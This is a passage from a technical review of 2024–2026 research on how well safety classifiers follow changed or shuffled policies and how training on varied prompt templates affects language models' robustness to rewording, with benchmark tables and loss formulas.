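Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took messages that broke a rule, removed only that rule from the policy, and measured how often the model's verdict correctly changed to "safe". The rate was 64 per cent for the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B and 82 per cent for its reasoning version, but only 36 per cent for DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained specifically to follow written policies.

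When the researchers removed the whole list of policy rules, DynaGuard's F1 fell from 56.6 to below 6, because it mostly answered "safe". Its verdicts evidently depended more on whether there was a list than on whether the relevant rule was present.

The comparison may make Qwen3-4B look better than it is, since its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9. A model that misses many violations will often answer "safe" after a deletion too, so a tester should count only messages that the model flagged before the deletion. The researchers also conclude that fine-tuning weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies, but they compared it with a model half its size rather than with the same model before fine-tuning.

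Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on another dataset, from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 72.8 per cent, and the reasoning version's hardly changed.

Li and colleagues trained their own classifier, LPG-4B, on about 40,000 examples, drawing a new list of rules for each one. About 30 per cent of the lists also included one or two rules from another policy. Each list kept any rule the message violated, so varying the lists did not change the verdict.

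DynaBench is a set of messages with long policies. In an altered version, the rules were shuffled in half of the examples and the violated rules were removed from 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. The accuracy of the classifier LPG-4B fell only from 73.9 per cent on the original to 72.2 per cent on the altered version, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8 to 59.5 per cent.

LPG-4B also performs internal reasoning steps before its verdict. A version trained on the same data without those steps scored 68.1 per cent on the altered test, still well above DynaGuard-4B. The varied lists may explain part of that difference, but LPG's training data also came from more sources, and there is no version trained on the same messages with fixed lists for comparison.

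### Changing what a rule allows

An operator can also keep a category but change what it permits. A medical site might allow nudity in teaching images, while a children's site blocks it everywhere. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such cases, with 265 images and 28 policies. Almost every image is acceptable under some policies but not others.

Their main measure uses pairs of prompts with the same image but opposite correct verdicts. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. One that always gives the same verdict for an image scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 25. The table compares this paired score with ordinary F1.

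| Classifier | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed, so this failure can go unnoticed if only ordinary F1 is measured. Except for PolicyShiftGuard, the specialised classifiers in the table did worse on the paired score than the three general-purpose models, although all three now have successors.

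Training on a single policy may be part of the cause. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled the same images under five policies, from one that permits everything to one that prohibits pictures of a kiss. They report that classifiers fine-tuned on one policy overfit to it and can lose the basic ability to follow instructions.

When Song and colleagues ran this test, the classifier QwenGuard-7B scored 32.8, compared with 48.7 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A classifier that Piao and colleagues had trained on QwenGuard's data by reinforcement learning scored 45.6, but its paired score on the other benchmark was only 4.0.

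### Randomised policies and matched pairs

Song and colleagues also ablated policy randomisation. In the first stage of training, they randomly changed the order and identifiers of the policy's categories and updated the identifier in the answer to match. Like shuffling Llama Guard's category numbers, this never changes the verdict.

Randomisation raised average F1 from 64.6 to 65.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 65.7 to 72.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the larger model's paired score fell from 67.2 to 57.5 on policies held out of training. The information argument explains why such changes might not help a model follow a redefined rule, but it does not predict a fall. Differences between training runs may account for some of the drop.

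The second stage used matched prompts, with the same image under a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it. Song and colleagues added a loss term that compares the two:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(unsafe | blocking policy) − s(unsafe | permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for the verdict "unsafe" and m is a chosen margin. The loss is zero only if the score is at least m higher under the blocking policy than under the other policy. A classifier that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is always m.

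With this term, average F1 after the second stage was 66.7 for the smaller model and 76.9 for the larger one. Without it, the scores were 56.1 and 59.2, both lower than after the first stage. This is surprising, because matched prompts with opposite answers already reward a model for using the policy.

Even with the pair loss, only the larger model became better at following held-out policies. Its paired score on them rose from 57.5 after the first stage to 70.4, but its score on familiar policies fell from 83.1 to 73.8. The smaller model's score on held-out policies fell from 52.2 to 50.5.

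## Varying the wording of the whole instruction

A model that is robust to rewording keeps its answer when only the wording changes, so it should give the same answer to "Find all the entities in the text" and "List every entity the text mentions". An obedient model should also change its answer when the meaning changes, for example to "Find all the entities except people".

A model that handles reworded prompts may not be able to use prompts with new content, and vice versa. The Sokoban models trained on a frozen prompt would probably look very robust to rewording, because they ignored the prompt. The dialogue tracker D3ST had the opposite weakness. It could use descriptions of unfamiliar services but lost accuracy when researchers reworded them.

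Random paraphrasing doesn't change the correct answer, so unlike the random action words in Sokoban, it doesn't increase a model's need to use the instruction. It can still stop the model from depending on one exact wording.

### Training on hundreds of paraphrases

In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension tasks. They had ten language models write prompts for each task, then set aside 400 for training and 50 for testing. During training, they switched to another random prompt every few steps. The table gives accuracy over the 50 test prompts, averaged over five test sets.

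| Prompts used in training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2 | 8.4 |
| One prompt written by people | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| One prompt, the most accurate on the training data | 80.3 | 3.6 |
| One prompt found by automatic search | 83.3 | 3.6 |
| 400 prompts, a new one every four steps | 87.5 | 1.3 |

The last row uses the same setting for every task. The paper's headline average of 87.6 combines results from different settings.

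Fine-tuning on a single prompt reduced the spread, and varying the prompt reduced it much further. About ten good prompts usually gave most of the benefit, so a developer does not need hundreds.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the form of the answers. The model trained on varied prompts finished the tests in about 1.0 hour on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 hours for those trained on one prompt. Wei, Shu and colleagues attribute the difference in time to shorter outputs. The models trained on one prompt may have added text around their answers when a prompt was unfamiliar.

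The 50 test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts and described tasks the model had trained on. A model that recognised the task from the question and ignored the prompt would do equally well under all 50. The small spread is therefore good evidence of robustness to rewording, but it does not show whether the model follows the prompt.

### Four ways to arrange templates in batches

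Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran a harder test, with new tasks as well as new prompts. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others, using several templates per dataset from PromptSource, a public collection of human-written templates. The test tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another and working out what a pronoun refers to.

The researchers used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B, and two larger ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. None had been through instruction tuning before. They compared four ways of filling a batch, the group of examples that a model processes together:

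- One template per dataset throughout training, as in ordinary instruction tuning.
- All templates and examples shuffled together at random.
- All the templates for an example in the same batch.
- Several templates per dataset, but only one in each batch, which is how PAFT works.

The main measure was Rouge-L, which scores how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's answer. Each cell shows the average score over all templates, followed by the score under the worst template for each dataset.

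| Arrangement | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| One template per dataset, five epochs | 0.519 / 0.354 | 0.494 / 0.242 | – | – |
| Random shuffling | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All templates for an example together | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
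| One template per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |

With one template per batch, the worst-template score rose by 0.141 on Qwen3-0.6B (from 0.308 to 0.449) and by 0.153 on Llama3.2-1B (from 0.210 to 0.363). Extra training does not explain most of this gain, since five epochs on a single template, which took roughly as many updates, produced only a fifth to a third of it.

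On Llama3.1-8B, every arrangement that used several templates lowered the worst-template score, although the average rose slightly. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that this model had less room for improvement because it already did well with one template. That would explain a small gain better than a drop in the worst-template score.

They recommend either using one template per batch or shuffling at random, and describe one template per batch as the most reliable way to improve the worst case. The table only partly supports this, because putting all the templates for an example together gave slightly better worst-template scores on three of the four models. The main drawback of grouping them this way on the small models was a lower best-template score.

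*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that uses the same datasets and models, ranks the arrangements differently. Random shuffling had the highest average on three of the four models, and the worst-template score on Llama3.1-8B rose from 0.495 to 0.523. The thesis used fewer training templates, so it is not an exact repeat. Still, the worst-template score for putting all templates together on Llama3.2-1B was 0.379 in the paper and 0.289 in the thesis, which is too large a difference between similar experiments for this measure to show which arrangement is best.

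There is much better evidence that using several templates works better than using one, at least for small models. In the thesis, adding templates generally improved both average and worst-case performance, though each addition helped less than the last. Choosing one good template was no substitute, since no single-template run matched random shuffling. The two small models also agreed on the best template for only about 30 per cent of datasets.

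### How much of the remaining gap comes from wording

Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40 to 57 per cent of performance. Averaged over the four models, their published scores give a gap of about 40 per cent when training uses all the templates for an example together, and about 56 per cent when it uses one template. The top of the reported range therefore seems to come from the single-template baseline.

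Some of this gap comes from differences in the answer words that templates expect. For the same dataset, one template might require "yes" and another "true". A model that answers "yes" to both has understood the question but failed to follow the second prompt, so it gets a Rouge-L score of zero there.

The thesis also reports scores for just the templates that have the same expected answer. For models trained with random shuffling, the gap was 33 to 60 per cent of the average score when all templates were included, and 10 to 24 per cent when only these were. Using fewer templates would narrow the gap anyway, but changes in the expected answer probably account for much of the difference.

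The researchers also gave the models a list of possible answers and took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. By this measure, training with one template per batch improved the worst-case score by 1.5 percentage points on Llama3.2-1B and not at all on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with Rouge-L gains of 15.3 and 14.1 points. These results also suggest that training on varied templates mainly taught the models to write answers in the expected form, which is useful but different from making better decisions when the wording is unfamiliar.

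### When templates call for opposite changes

A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would lower the loss fastest. Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated a separate gradient for each template. For 57 per cent of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B and 64 per cent of the trainable ones in Llama3.1-8B, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18 to 20 per cent of their magnitude. The conflict was strongest in the earliest layers, which fits the idea that it comes from surface wording.

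The researchers use this conflict to explain why putting all the templates for an example in one batch worked less well. But the percentages make the conflict sound worse than it is, because a parameter counts as conflicting even if only one template's gradient differs in direction from the rest. With six templates and random directions, about 97 per cent of parameters would count. The average cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so the gradients agreed considerably.

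Using one template per batch moves much of the disagreement from within one update to successive updates, rather than removing it. Batches that contain every template for an example also hold fewer different examples, which could lower performance even without any conflict between templates.

Sadrieh tried to resolve the conflict directly with two gradient-merging methods, PROMPT-TIES and PROMPT-DARE. Suppose three templates call for changes of +3, +2 and −4 to the same parameter. Ordinary averaging gives +0.33, so the parameter barely moves. PROMPT-TIES works in three steps:

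1. It sets the smallest 20 per cent of the entries in each template's gradient to zero. Suppose all three changes survive.
2. It adds up the changes in each direction, finds 5 for an increase and 4 for a decrease, and chooses the increase.
3. It averages only the changes in the chosen direction, which gives +2.5.

PROMPT-DARE replaces the first step. It drops 20 per cent of the entries at random and enlarges the others to compensate.

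The thesis measures how much the score for a single example varies across templates. It leaves out examples that the model fails under every template, since a model that is always wrong would otherwise look perfectly stable. The table gives this variance, averaged over examples and datasets.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffling | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
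| All templates for an example together | 0.111 | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| PROMPT-TIES | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| PROMPT-DARE | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.029 |

Merging roughly halved the variance on the two small models. The average score with PROMPT-TIES was 0.7 points lower than with random shuffling on Qwen3-0.6B and 2.2 points lower on Llama3.2-1B.

The larger models gained little or nothing. Sadrieh trained them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and suggests that they gained less because gradients for these matrices are harder to combine entry by entry. Model size could also be the reason, because Sadrieh used LoRA on both large models and neither small one.

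Lower variance did little to improve scores on the worst template. The best template often differs between examples, and on average 54 per cent of the gap between templates within an example disappears when scores are averaged over a dataset. Consistent answers can also be wrong. PROMPT-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of six difficult examples sampled, and at least one of those answers was incorrect.

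The methods also need enough memory to store a separate gradient for each template, so they suit a developer who is fully fine-tuning a small model and cares about consistency on individual inputs.

### Why two added losses did not generalise

Researchers have also tried to reward consistency by adding a term to the loss. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) introduced PPCL, which trains on an input and an altered version of it together:

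loss = λ₁ × loss on the original + λ₂ × loss on the altered version + λ₃ × JS(p, q)

Here p and q are the model's output probabilities for the two versions, and the λs set the weight of each term. For paraphrases, PPCL first averages the probabilities over all the tokens of the answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. JS divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other, and "no" the remaining probability each time, JS is about 0.15 bits.

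CoIN, from *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), works on the model's internal representations. It pulls together the representations of an example under two wordings and pushes apart those of different examples:

contrastive loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

In this formula, s⁺ is the cosine similarity between two wordings of the same example, each s⁻ is the similarity to a different example, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes the two. In the original paper, CoIN made models more robust to changes in instructions, from altered characters to full paraphrases.

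When Sadrieh and Štefánik reproduced PPCL and CoIN, neither did reliably better than simply varying the templates. On Llama3.2-1B, the worst-template score was 0.316 with PPCL and 0.302 with CoIN, compared with 0.363 for one template per batch. But CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, and on Llama3.1-8B only CoIN's worst-template score exceeded the single-template baseline, at 0.530 against 0.519.

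The researchers then checked whether each added loss had its intended effect. PPCL reduced divergence as intended, but only on the training tasks. With new examples from those tasks, its divergence on Llama3.2-1B was 0.024, the lowest of any method, compared with 0.109 after training on one template and 0.032 with random shuffling alone. On new tasks, PPCL's divergence was 0.088, the highest of any method, compared with 0.070 for the single-template model.

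CoIN failed in a different way. It applies its loss at the last token of the correct answer. There it separated examples very well, scoring 0.74 to 0.79, while other methods scored at most 0.063. Most of this advantage disappeared at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. Training pairs with different meanings also had different answers, so the model could satisfy the loss by representing the answer it had just been given, without interpreting the prompt any better.

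Sadrieh tried moving the loss to the end of the prompt on the two small models. The representations became much better separated, but the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and 4.4 on Qwen3-0.6B. Producing better-separated representations directly did not improve performance, even though methods with better separation had otherwise tended to perform better.

These tests used one implementation of each method. The researchers tuned PPCL's weight on only the two small models and used the published settings for CoIN, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

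A more basic limitation is that neither loss, as tested, compares two instructions with different meanings for the same text. A model that ignored its instruction would incur no PPCL penalty, because its output would be the same under every wording. PolicyShiftGuard's pair loss instead penalises a classifier that gives the same verdict under conflicting policies. A developer who wants a model to follow its instructions however they are worded needs training pairs of instructions that mean the same thing and pairs that conflict.

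### When one fixed instruction reduces sensitivity

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to rewording even when the training instruction never changes. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used a single instruction. Choi then ranked passages under ten paraphrases not used in training and calculated the standard deviation of the ranking score (0 to 1) across them.

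| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, with a short instruction | After, with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Sensitivity fell by 67 to 71 per cent in the smallest model and by 54 to 57 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter model. At 8 billion parameters, the change was not statistically distinguishable from zero with either training instruction, but the difference between the two instructions was statistically significant and had the same sign in all three training runs. Gemma-2-9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be chance, and Mistral-7B showed none.

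This is consistent with the case for varied prompts, because Choi compared fine-tuning with no fine-tuning, whereas Sadrieh and Štefánik compared several templates with one. The PAFT results show both effects: one fixed prompt cut the spread from 8.4 to 4.8, and varied prompts cut it to 1.3. Choi's task was also easier in this respect, because the models were tested on the task they had trained on and the two permitted labels never changed.

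Lower sensitivity to paraphrasing may even be a symptom of the frozen-prompt shortcut, since paraphrases hardly affect a model that ignores its instruction. To rule this out, a tester could tell the model to answer "Relevant" when a passage does not answer the query, then compare its scores under the new and old meanings of the label.

### Free generation and forced choice

How a tester obtains a model's answer can also change the conclusion. In free generation the model writes its answer, while in forced choice the software compares the probabilities of the permitted labels and picks the more probable one. Choi compared the two methods on a dataset of online shopping searches, where Qwen3-8B had to decide whether a product was relevant to the search.

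| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After, with instruction E1 | After, with instruction E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Standard deviation, forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

The model appeared more sensitive to wording after fine-tuning when tested with free generation, but not when tested with forced choice. Average accuracy was about the same under both methods, and 99.8 per cent of the written answers were valid labels, so formatting errors do not explain the difference.

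The changes are small, however, and Choi gives confidence intervals only for the passage-ranking task. The ten test instructions also included the ones used in training. After training on E1, free-generation accuracy under E1 rose from 64.8 to 70.3 per cent, while the standard deviation of the published averages across the other nine instructions fell from about 0.013 to 0.008. The apparent loss of robustness in that case therefore came from the improvement on E1.

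Forced choice suits software that selects a label from the probabilities, but it can hide failures in a system that writes its answers. A tester should therefore use the method the finished system will use.

### How many different instructions obedience requires

An older paper, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), examined how many instructions a model must see before it can follow new ones. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each prompt gave a rule and a string. For example, the rule "replace *ab* with *x*" turns "cabd" into "cxd".

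The researchers kept the training set at one million examples and varied the number of distinct rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of each training rule, while models trained on at least 1,000 always did. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

Every rule required a different replacement, so a model could not succeed by ignoring the instruction. With few rules, though, it could simply recognise each one and recall a memorised replacement. Randomisation that changes the answer may therefore fail if there are too few alternatives.

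In PAFT, about ten prompts were enough to make the model less dependent on wording, but they were all ways of making the same request. The 400 rewriting rules were different requests, and models needed that many to learn to follow new ones. The exact threshold comes from small models on an artificial task, so it is not a target for instruction tuning.

The variety of the rules mattered as well as their number. Models trained only on rules about repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", scored zero on less restricted rules. Models trained on a combination of three restricted kinds of pattern generalised beyond all three. An uneven training set, in which a few rules supplied most of the examples, badly hurt models trained on 1,000 rules but had little effect on those trained on many more.

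Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which had already learned simple replacement in pre-training, on the harder task of replacing a word in a sentence and then encrypting the new word. More distinct instructions again helped. With too few, the model handled only the cases where the word was absent and the correct answer was the unchanged sentence.
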